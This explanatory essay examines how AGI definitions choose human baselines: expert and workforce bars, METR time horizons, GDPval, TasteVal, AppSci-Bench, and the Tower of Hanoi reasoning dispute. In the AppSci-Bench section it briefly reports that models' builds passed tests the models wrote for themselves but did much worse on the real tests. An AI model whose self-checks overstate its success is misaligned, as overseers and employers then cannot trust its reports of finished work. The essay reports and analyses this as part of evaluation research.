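Even a representative sample of adults contains few people who can read an X-ray, audit a bank or design a bridge. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI can read X-rays learns almost nothing by comparing it with the median adult, who can't read them. An expert baseline compares the AI with the people it would work beside or replace.

This anchor also suits predictions about the economy. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) expect job displacement to become a serious risk around the point where AI matches the top tenth of skilled adults at most mental tasks, because more and more industries could then replace people with machines.

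The main objection to requiring expert performance is that nobody is an expert in everything. Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable occupations and each person has trained for one. The best radiologist would outperform other people at 1% of the work. A machine that matched the median worker in every occupation would do worse than half the radiologists and half the lawyers, but no human could do more than a small fraction of its work. Requiring a machine to be an expert at most work therefore compares it with a workforce rather than a person.

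The right comparison depends on the question. If we want to know whether a machine has the general intelligence that people have, we shouldn't demand something that no person has. If we want to predict its impact, a workforce is a sensible comparison, because economies run on workforces and a developer can run many copies of one model, each doing a different job. But calling the result "human level" is misleading if readers picture one human.

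### "Most economically valuable work"

The best-known expert bar is probably in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which requires an AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition focuses on what a machine achieves and suggests a way to measure it, since people already put prices on work. Morris and colleagues count both as strengths. But applying the definition requires deciding what almost every word in it means.

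"Most" could refer to workers, hours or wages. Suppose a town has 900 clerks who earn $40,000 each and 100 surgeons who earn $400,000 each. If a machine outperforms all the clerks and none of the surgeons, it outperforms 90% of the workers, but they earn only 47% of the wages.

OpenAI's use of "work" could include laying bricks, but Morris and colleagues doubt that the company meant this, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, although they may help someone become a successful chief executive.

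"Humans" is the hardest word to interpret in the charter's definition. Morris and colleagues say the definition best matches a machine at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. That seems too high, because an employer gains from any machine that is slightly better than the worker it replaces, or equally good and cheaper. If "humans" means the typical professional in each job, the bar is just above the 50th percentile.

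The charter is also lenient in one respect, because a machine could be useless at just under half of all paid work and still meet OpenAI's definition. A machine would fail Legg's test for minimal AGI if it were weak at even one thing that typical adults can do. A machine might therefore pass the expert bar before the typical-adult bar, even though experts are better than typical adults in their fields.

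OpenAI now seems to put less weight on the term. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that a new statement of principles by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, focuses less on a future AGI and more on the present. The old wording still has consequences because companies have signed contracts that refer to AGI.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues, including Legg, wanted to replace the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. Their framework, Levels of AGI, rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Ordinary software, such as a calculator, is at level 0.

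| Level | Minimum performance | Example limited to a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the chess computer |
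| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". A general system earns a level by reaching that level's minimum on most mental tasks, and it may do far better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" and thought no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level they consider closest to many earlier definitions of AGI.

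Above level 1, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. To rate a machine's English writing, for example, researchers would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. In chess, this rule excludes people who don't know how to play, so a machine that can't play no longer matches the median human.

This also means that a "Competent AGI" has to match roughly a typical adult at common skills but a specialist at rare ones. In a country where nearly everyone reads, the median reader is close to the median adult. But if 2% of adults can program, the median programmer is at the 99th percentile of all adults.

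This qualification is easy to omit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as a single human, which it specifies as median human level on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with "Competent AGI". The median human can't program, so two researchers could agree that a machine must reach "Competent AGI" but disagree about whether to expect it to write software.

The percentile also depends on who counts as skilled. Suppose one million people program for a living, another nine million have taken a course, and every professional is better than every learner. The 90th percentile of all ten million is the weakest professional, while the 90th percentile of professionals is someone better than nine out of ten colleagues. A machine that programs like a below-median professional is therefore "Expert" if learners count as skilled and below "Competent" if only professionals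 do.

Morris and colleagues deliberately left these choices open. They describe what a benchmark should look like without proposing one, and they expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out that the framework doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system must perform to count as general, or how to establish the human skill levels. Until someone fills those gaps, the levels are useful vocabulary, but two people can apply them to the same model and disagree about its level.

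### Ten tasks for one machine

Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did choose specific tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet in December 2024 on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten things by the end of 2027. They describe four as tasks one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as close to the limits of the most proficient humans. In the order of their list:

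- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; do much the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; build more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
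- **The most proficient humans:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Anyone who managed the first six tasks would still need two of the last four. A great novelist who also writes great non-fiction, great screenplays, sound legal briefs and flawless software would pass, but there may be no such person alive. Even some of the "ordinary" tasks have a high bar, since Marcus and Brundage later clarified that the obituaries must be as good as those in the New York Times.

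In their defence, Marcus and Brundage said that doing eight of these ten things would be strong evidence of general intelligence, not a requirement for it. A novelist who can't code is generally intelligent, and a machine that does only five of the ten might be too. The list becomes unfair only if a critic treats failure as proof that AGI hasn't arrived. According to AGI Society, Marcus cited these criteria when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

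The rules are more lenient than the list suggests. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but a developer may adapt a system to each task, and the judges can allow roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Marcus and Brundage justify this by noting that people also can't write an Oscar-calibre screenplay without having seen a film. Brundage will donate $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will donate $2,000 if Brundage wins, so Brundage needed to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to break even.

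The grouping reflects what people find hard. Converting proofs is in the top group, yet AI systems now do it routinely, as they did for many of OpenAI's October results. The test the pair agreed on for their bet is harder, since it would require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Even so, AI looks much closer to passing that test than to winning a Pulitzer.

### Difficulty in expert hours

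METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long tasks take an expert and then finds the task length at which an AI starts to fail. This avoids asking whether the AI is "an expert". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from software engineering and research.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the same tasks as AI agents. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve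 to its chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other reliability *p*, with the formula that METR (2026) provides:

horizon at reliability p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. For 80% reliability, the term in brackets is 1/4. If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if *β* is 0.5, it is a sixteenth.

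The choice of reliability therefore matters a great deal. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%. It was fair to summarize the same model as able to do either half a day or half an hour of expert work, depending on the reliability required.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. By early March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours at 50% reliability. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports on METR's November update, in which GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and Astra's success rate falls with task length as steeply as Opus 4.5's did, its 80% horizon would be a little under four hours.

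A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. People of a given skill are uneven too, but METR treats everyone who finished a task as one average expert in its curve.

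#### The experts who failed

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose four engineers try a task. One finishes in two hours, one in eight, and two give up. The geometric mean of the successful times is four hours, so this becomes a four-hour task, although only one of the four engineers finished it in that time. An AI that succeeds on half its attempts does better than these engineers would with a four-hour limit. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline has the same flaw, which in both cases understates how well the AI compares with everyone who tried.

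Lack of context has the opposite effect. METR's professionals have never seen the project, so they are probably slower than people doing similar work in their own jobs. METR suggests treating a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has maintained the same software for years might need twenty minutes. An employer who reads "two hours of expert work" will probably picture someone who already knows the project.

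#### Is an hour always an hour?

Expert time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take experts about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

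For the longest tasks, the expert may be hypothetical. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that there are few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses than measurements. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

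METR has since added longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update and describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the new tests that models designed for AI systems useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI can therefore match experts on a week of work whose result a program can check, but do worse than them on a short task that requires judgement.

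The gap between AI's performance on tests and on real jobs may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with the METR horizons predicted from the same models' general capability scores. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap could come from whose working time is used to measure a task. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own staff need, and a contractor would need six times as long, a sixfold gap would appear even if the AI did equally well on tests and on the job. The messiness of real work would still have to account for a remaining gap of five to seven times.

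### Judging the finished product

Time does not measure quality beyond pass or fail. GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, compares the work itself. Professionals from 44 occupations contributed tasks from their own fields, such as drafting a legal brief or building a financial spreadsheet, along with a finished human version of each. Other professionals in the same occupation chose the better of the human's work and the AI's without knowing which was which.

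This is closer to what an employer cares about than an exam score, but the headline number is easy to misread because OpenAI counts the AI's ties along with its wins. An AI that wins 40% of the comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% is level with the professionals, yet it scores 60%. The professionals would also score 60% if their ties were counted the same way, so a score above 50% doesn't by itself show that the AI is better.

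An overall average also makes the whole workforce the bar again. A single model that matched humans on average across the 44 occupations could stand in for accountants, nurses and film editors, at least for the part of their work that produces a file. But an accountancy firm couldn't learn from that average how the model compares with accountants.

*TasteVal* sets a higher bar in a much narrower field. Its expert baseline for designing machine-learning experiments is the best human attempt at each of eight tasks. If three equally skilled experts try a task and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 8.5 points above their average. With two experts, the difference is 5.6 points. The AI's score gets no such boost because it is an average over six runs per task.

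Models and experts are compared by computing time, and each can use one powerful chip for 40 hours. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model gets there in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed a bit less than half as much computing time as the best expert. An average model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human, mostly because the researchers counted the experts' time at $119 an hour.

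The experts were still better at judging whether a result was just chance. The strongest of them first measured how much scores vary when the same experiment is run twice, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

The researchers found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 final model submissions they classified, or in the human submissions. Of the human submissions, 20% followed standard recipes, 72% combined published ideas and 8% modified a published idea. Beating this expert baseline shows that a model can do good, ordinary research in a field where progress is easy to score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts always had the scoring method.

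### Does an expert get to use AI?

In TasteVal, Claude Opus 4.8 programmed and ran the experiments for both the experts and the models under test. This is a sensible way to isolate one skill, but the baseline then measures a human and an AI working together, so it doesn't show how well either would do the whole job alone.

AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, so an expert who works without it is no longer doing the job as colleagues do it. Someone who has used an assistant every day for two years may also be out of practice at working alone, so an expert tested without AI could perform worse than the same person would have in 2022.

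Morris and colleagues anticipated the problem and illustrated it with a self-driving car. To decide whether the car is safe enough, we should compare it with a driver who has the usual assistance, because few people will be choosing between a self-driving car and an ordinary car with no modern safety technology.

Suppose an expert scores 60 on a task alone, an AI scores 75 alone, and the two together score 85. The AI is 15 points above "expert level" if the expert works alone, but 10 points below it if the expert can use the AI. The unaided score is the right baseline for asking whether machines have matched human expertise, while a firm thinking of dismissing the expert needs the aided score, because it shows that the expert adds 10 points to what the AI scores alone.

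The baseline set by an expert using AI rises whenever the AI improves. If next year's model scores 85 alone and an expert using it scores 92, the AI will have gained 10 points but will still be "below expert level". It can match this baseline only when the expert adds nothing or makes the result worse. That would be a very demanding definition of AGI, but it is close to what most people fear when they worry about losing their jobs.

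Sometimes an unaided baseline isn't possible. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do the job of an applied scientist who builds AI agents for businesses. The model has to interview a simulated customer who reveals details only when asked, explore the company's data, and build and test an agent that can, for example, check invoices or rebook flights. Because the product is an AI agent, it would need a language model to run even if a human did all the design and programming by hand. Researchers who want an expert baseline would have to distinguish the AI inside the product from the AI that helps build it.

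The best result was 59.1%, from Claude Opus 5. Judging whether an expert would do better also requires knowing how the score works. For each test case, Srivastava and colleagues take the lowest score across three separately built agents, because a business needs reliability. A human expert can't build the same thing from scratch three times, since the second attempt would benefit from the first, so the nearest equivalent is three different experts. If they scored 50, 70 and 90 on a case, the expert baseline would be 50 under this rule, 70 as an average and 90 under TasteVal's rule.

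Some of the failures would worry an employer whatever the baseline. Opus 5 drew out only 65% of the customer's requirements. Across the models, 65% of builds got nearly full marks on tests the model wrote for itself, but the agents did much worse on the real tests.

### From crowd workers to committees

These baselines all use different people and different units. In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tries to put several kinds of human on one scale. The paper builds on a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that ranks AI models and benchmarks together and is closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model earns a high score by doing well on tests where other models do poorly. The Policy Lab collected human results from the literature, sorted them into groups, and entered each group as if it were another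 AI model.

| Group | Who is in it | Score | When leading AI passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | people with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | specialists with PhDs, or expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | combined results of several experts | 2.97 | not by GPT-5, at 2.81 |
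| Top performer | elite performers, such as Olympiad medallists | 4.53 | projected for October 2027 |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data, so the table stops in 2025. The dates come from straight lines fitted to the leading models' scores.

The order looks sensible only because the Policy Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests such as HellaSwag, which people find easy but older AI models found hard. Because the scale bases difficulty on how much AI struggles, people who got nearly everything right on these tests appeared highly capable. Experts had mostly taken hard science exams, on which they lost marks. Few researchers pay chemists to answer common-sense questions, so the data didn't show that chemists could answer them too.

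The Policy Lab tested this explanation by filling in some of the missing results. Wherever average people had scored over 90%, it assumed that generalists and experts would score 100%. Most expert groups then moved back above the average human. The average human still ranked higher than seems right. Average people had no results on the hardest tests, where they would have done badly.

Removing the common-sense tests corrects the order of the human groups, but it also removes the tests, such as ARC-AGI, on which ordinary people had the greatest advantage over AI. "AI passed the average human in late 2022" is therefore a claim about technical and scientific tests, as the Policy Lab says. One commenter objected that the claims clearly can't be true in some sense, because average humans, generalists and experts are all still employable. The Policy Lab replied that real experts had taken these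 tests and done worse than the leading models. That is correct, but the label "average human" is still misleading, because a single scale can't show that someone is better than a machine at common sense and worse at chemistry.

The tiers also rest on little data, typically two to four results each. On a test of competition mathematics, the "skilled generalist" is one computer science PhD student and the "top performer" is one man with three Olympiad gold medals. One of the two results in the "committee" tier is the 35% from the FrontierMath competition, a panel score that no actual team achieved. The other is 79.6% in finance, which measures how often experts agreed with each other.

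The confidence interval for the top tier's projected date runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but it doesn't include any uncertainty about how good top performers are. The projected date already looks too late for mathematics, at least, because by the autumn of 2026 AI was solving well-known open problems that elite mathematicians had failed to solve.

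## Should the bar be an idealised human?

Even Olympiad medallists get tired, make slips and run out of time to learn new things. Some definitions of AGI set the bar at an idealised person without these limits. Chollet's definition relies on an ideal learner, who could pick up any skill that any human can. Another ideal is the flawless worker, who never slips, tires or runs short of time. This ideal came up in a 2025 dispute over whether language models can reason, when critics faulted models for mistakes that many people would also make on long puzzles.

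### Learning any skill a human can

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills, and treats only that ability as intelligence. One reason is that developers can put skill into a machine themselves. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but only because its programmer had already worked out how to solve them.

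Chollet therefore wants tests whose tasks are new to both the system and its developers. He ranks systems by how far they can generalise beyond what they have already encountered. An image classifier trained on many photos of cats and dogs can label new ones. A more flexible system could cope with situations its designers didn't foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Chollet uses "generality" to mean the ability to handle entirely new kinds of task anywhere within human experience. He considers it unreasonable to ask for "universality", which would cover any task in the universe.

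ARC Prize's short definition of AGI is a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't specify which human. "Any skill a human can" suggests the most gifted person in each field, but the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 is the median player who finished a level, a much more ordinary person.

"Efficiently" is also ambiguous. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper mentions data, time, computing power and risk, then uses the number of actions to stand for all of them. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on that measure, but people are almost certainly still far more energy-efficient. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a human brain through one attempted game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, while Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. Astra's price covers much more than electricity, but the ratio is about 500,000 to one.

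ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry, that a definition built around one type of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that type. One way to check is to test whether a model that has worked out a puzzle's rule can also use it in closely related tasks, as *PotARCin* (2026) sets out to do with ARC-AGI-1.

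Byrnes (2024) takes a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence*. He thinks AGI is about working out how to do unfamiliar things, rather than already knowing how to do many things. He imagines giving an AI seed capital and asking it to found a company. The AI would have to find out what customers want, whom to hire and which laws apply, and nobody could give it a complete list of these problems in advance.

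It is easy to exaggerate how well real people reason in unfamiliar fields. Someone who has never studied chemistry can't reason well about chemical reactions, though they could after taking a degree. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that AI systems reason well only in fields they know a lot about, whereas human reasoning "is not bound by domain knowledge". Since people also need that knowledge but can acquire it, the contrast is about learning, and it is strongest if models can't learn a new field after training.

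### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. If it could, "that would be AGI".

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, and heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as adding, "And I mean all." He also says that solving an existing conjecture isn't enough, because the great advances come from people who think of new ones. By that standard, even the Riemann hypothesis result falls short, since Riemann posed the problem in 1859.

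In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind explains why general relativity is a good example. He distinguishes finding patterns in data, deducing consequences from assumptions, and inventing new explanations. He thinks AI has mastered patterns and is quickly mastering deduction, but lacks a mechanism for inventing explanations. Einstein had little data pointing to his theory, so finding patterns would not have been enough.

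The test would be difficult to run fairly. Researchers would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training text, including modern footnotes to old books, and they would have much less text to train on. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a smaller experiment in which Michael Hla trained a model on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. Leading models train on trillions of tokens. If a model trained on so little text failed, we couldn't tell whether it was unable to invent theories or just had too little training text to reason well.

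Einstein had read far less text than Hla used for training. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 1.3 billion words in thirty years, less than a tenth of Hla's training text. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, would probably count a model's need for more text against it, because he says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people and still learn and reason better.

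### Does only a genius pass?

The obvious objection to Hassabis's test is that almost everyone would fail it. A critic on LessWrong raises the same objection to Byrnes, agreeing that AGI is about solving new problems but not that it must do so at the level of a human genius.

Defenders can reply that the standard describes what human minds can do, not what each person does. Suppose there are 100 trades and each takes ten years to learn. A gifted person might be able to learn any of them, but a working life has time for only about four. It would be unfair to say that this person lacks general intelligence because they can't do the other 96. A fairer test would be to choose one trade and see whether they can learn it. A machine could be given the same test, so it wouldn't have to match a whole workforce at once.

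The reply works less well for general relativity. Thousands of physicists in 1911 had the necessary training and access to the same journals as Einstein, but almost none of them could have produced the theory. A test that only one person in a generation passes is like a panel score, where one success counts as a success for all of humanity.

Einstein showed that a human brain can make this kind of discovery, so it is reasonable to want a machine that can. But nearly every physicist would also fail the test, so failing it does not show a lack of general intelligence.

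Hassabis presents the test as sufficient for AGI, not required, but passing it might not meet his own definition, which requires all human cognitive abilities. AI's abilities are uneven, so a machine could derive general relativity and still be unable to keep a shop's accounts.

### Competence and performance

The flawless worker raises a different problem, which is how to tell a lack of ability from a slip. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, what someone is able to do in principle, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. English speakers struggle with "The cat that the dog that the boy owned chased escaped" because they run out of working memory, although the sentence uses the same grammar as "The cat that the dog chased escaped". A monolingual English speaker who fails to understand Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

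In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that we should distinguish performance from competence in machines, as psychologists already do in babies and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that unsupported objects fall, and they drop toys partly because they can't control their hands well.

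Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer, and gives an example of each from image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photo of a cat can make a computer label it a dog, while people see no difference. When researchers made the computer view photos through a simulated human retina, the changes needed to fool it looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the photo briefly often called it a dog.
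- Give people the machine's limits. A computer labelled a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd until you learn that it had to pick from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the computer more often than chance would predict.
- Adapt the task to each. People's ability to recognise an object from a small piece of a photo drops suddenly when the piece gets too small, while computers seemed to get worse gradually. But researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. With pieces chosen to suit the computers, the computers' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

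Some differences remain after such adjustments. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Poor human eyesight couldn't explain this gap, since people did better, and neither could the answer options, since people and networks chose from the same two.

Language models also share some of our reasoning errors. Consider the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." Every statement is true, but the argument is invalid, as you can see by replacing "roses" with "dogs". People often accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion, and researchers have found the same bias in language models. Someone who spots the mistake with dogs but misses it with roses has the logical ability but failed to use it. If a model shows the same pattern, we should explain its failure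 the same way.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The most public argument about slips and abilities began in June 2025, when Apple researchers tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used four puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you first move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest, then put the other *n* − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

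fewest moves for n disks = 2ⁿ − 1

Five disks take at least 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move meant failure, but they didn't need to find the shortest solution.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and failed with eight. The other reasoning models' accuracy also fell to near zero beyond some level of difficulty on each puzzle. As the models approached that level, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

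### Did the models run out of space?

The best-known reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. It began as a joke and contained mathematical errors, as Marcus points out in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, but its main points still deserve an answer.

Lawsen argues that long solutions don't fit within a model's output limit. Each move takes about ten tokens and Claude's limit was 64,000, so the full list of moves fits for at most 12 disks. But the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early.

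Lawrence Chan reran the test and found some support for this. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), he reports that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full list would be too long, described the correct method, and then gave a wrong list without working through it. This explains the shorter reasoning on hard puzzles but not the failures at eight disks.

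Lawsen's next objection concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues write that they used a three-person boat for the larger puzzles, but a commenter on Chan's post noticed that their appendix seems to limit this to five pairs, so it is unclear whether they used impossible puzzles. Either way, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

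Finally, Lawsen asked models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, compares this to a student using software in an exam meant to test whether they understand calculus. He adds that a model could have copied the program from the web, which is possible because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. But the models could also explain the method, so it seems unlikely that they failed at eight disks because they didn't know what to do.

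### Small errors over many moves

Even a very reliable player will probably make a mistake somewhere in a long solution. If each move is correct with probability *p* and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is *p* multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
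| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A player who gets 99% of moves right would look competent with five disks but hopeless with ten, because the longer puzzle gives more chances for error. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of moves grew, and a mathematical model of accumulating random errors fitted the results.

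A constant error rate probably doesn't fully explain the Apple results, though. Eight disks take just over twice as many moves as seven, so if the error rate were constant, the success rate at eight would be roughly the square of the rate at seven. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus puts Claude's success rate with seven disks at under 80%. If it was close to 80%, Claude should have solved eight disks about 64% of the time, but it almost never did. Either its moves became less reliable in longer solutions or it sometimes gave up.

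Newer models also struggle with harder puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine types of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% past a certain difficulty, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The researchers argue that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles get harder, so a sudden collapse suggests shallow tricks. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this argument. It is the same calculation as in the table above, and it predicts a sharp drop even for someone who understands the puzzle perfectly but occasionally slips.

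By November 2025, a system built from language models had solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how the system split the task into single moves and had copies of a model vote on each one. If three independent copies are each right 99% of the time, the majority is right 99.97% of the time, which raises the chance of a perfect ten-disk solution from 0.003% to about 74%. A million moves need much greater reliability, but the result shows that the length of a solution is not a fundamental barrier for a system that checks its work, even if a single model working alone still fails.

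### People fail too

Shojaee and colleagues reported no human results on their puzzles. Marcus acknowledges that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Chan writes that he almost certainly couldn't list 1,023 moves without an error, and that he would write a program instead, as the models do.

Marcus also says that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the puzzle with practice. One of Chan's commenters objects that the child has a toy to play with. The models had to produce a written list of moves, with no pegs to look at and no way to undo a move after submitting it. For a fair comparison, either the model should be able to move disks one at a time and see the result, or the child should have to dictate all 255 moves in advance. Firestone's advice about adapting the task to each side applies almost exactly here.

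Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple researchers, told Marcus that, in his view, the models' written reasoning shows that their process isn't logical, and that they failed even when given the method. He said the argument was never that only models have limits. His points make a better argument than the collapse alone, but as Chan points out, the models had already learned the method, so giving it to them provided nothing they lacked.

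Marcus thinks the comparison with people sets the bar too low. He argues that we built computers to do long calculations without errors, and that an AGI should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. He adds that people often fail because of poor memory, which shouldn't limit a machine with gigabytes of it.

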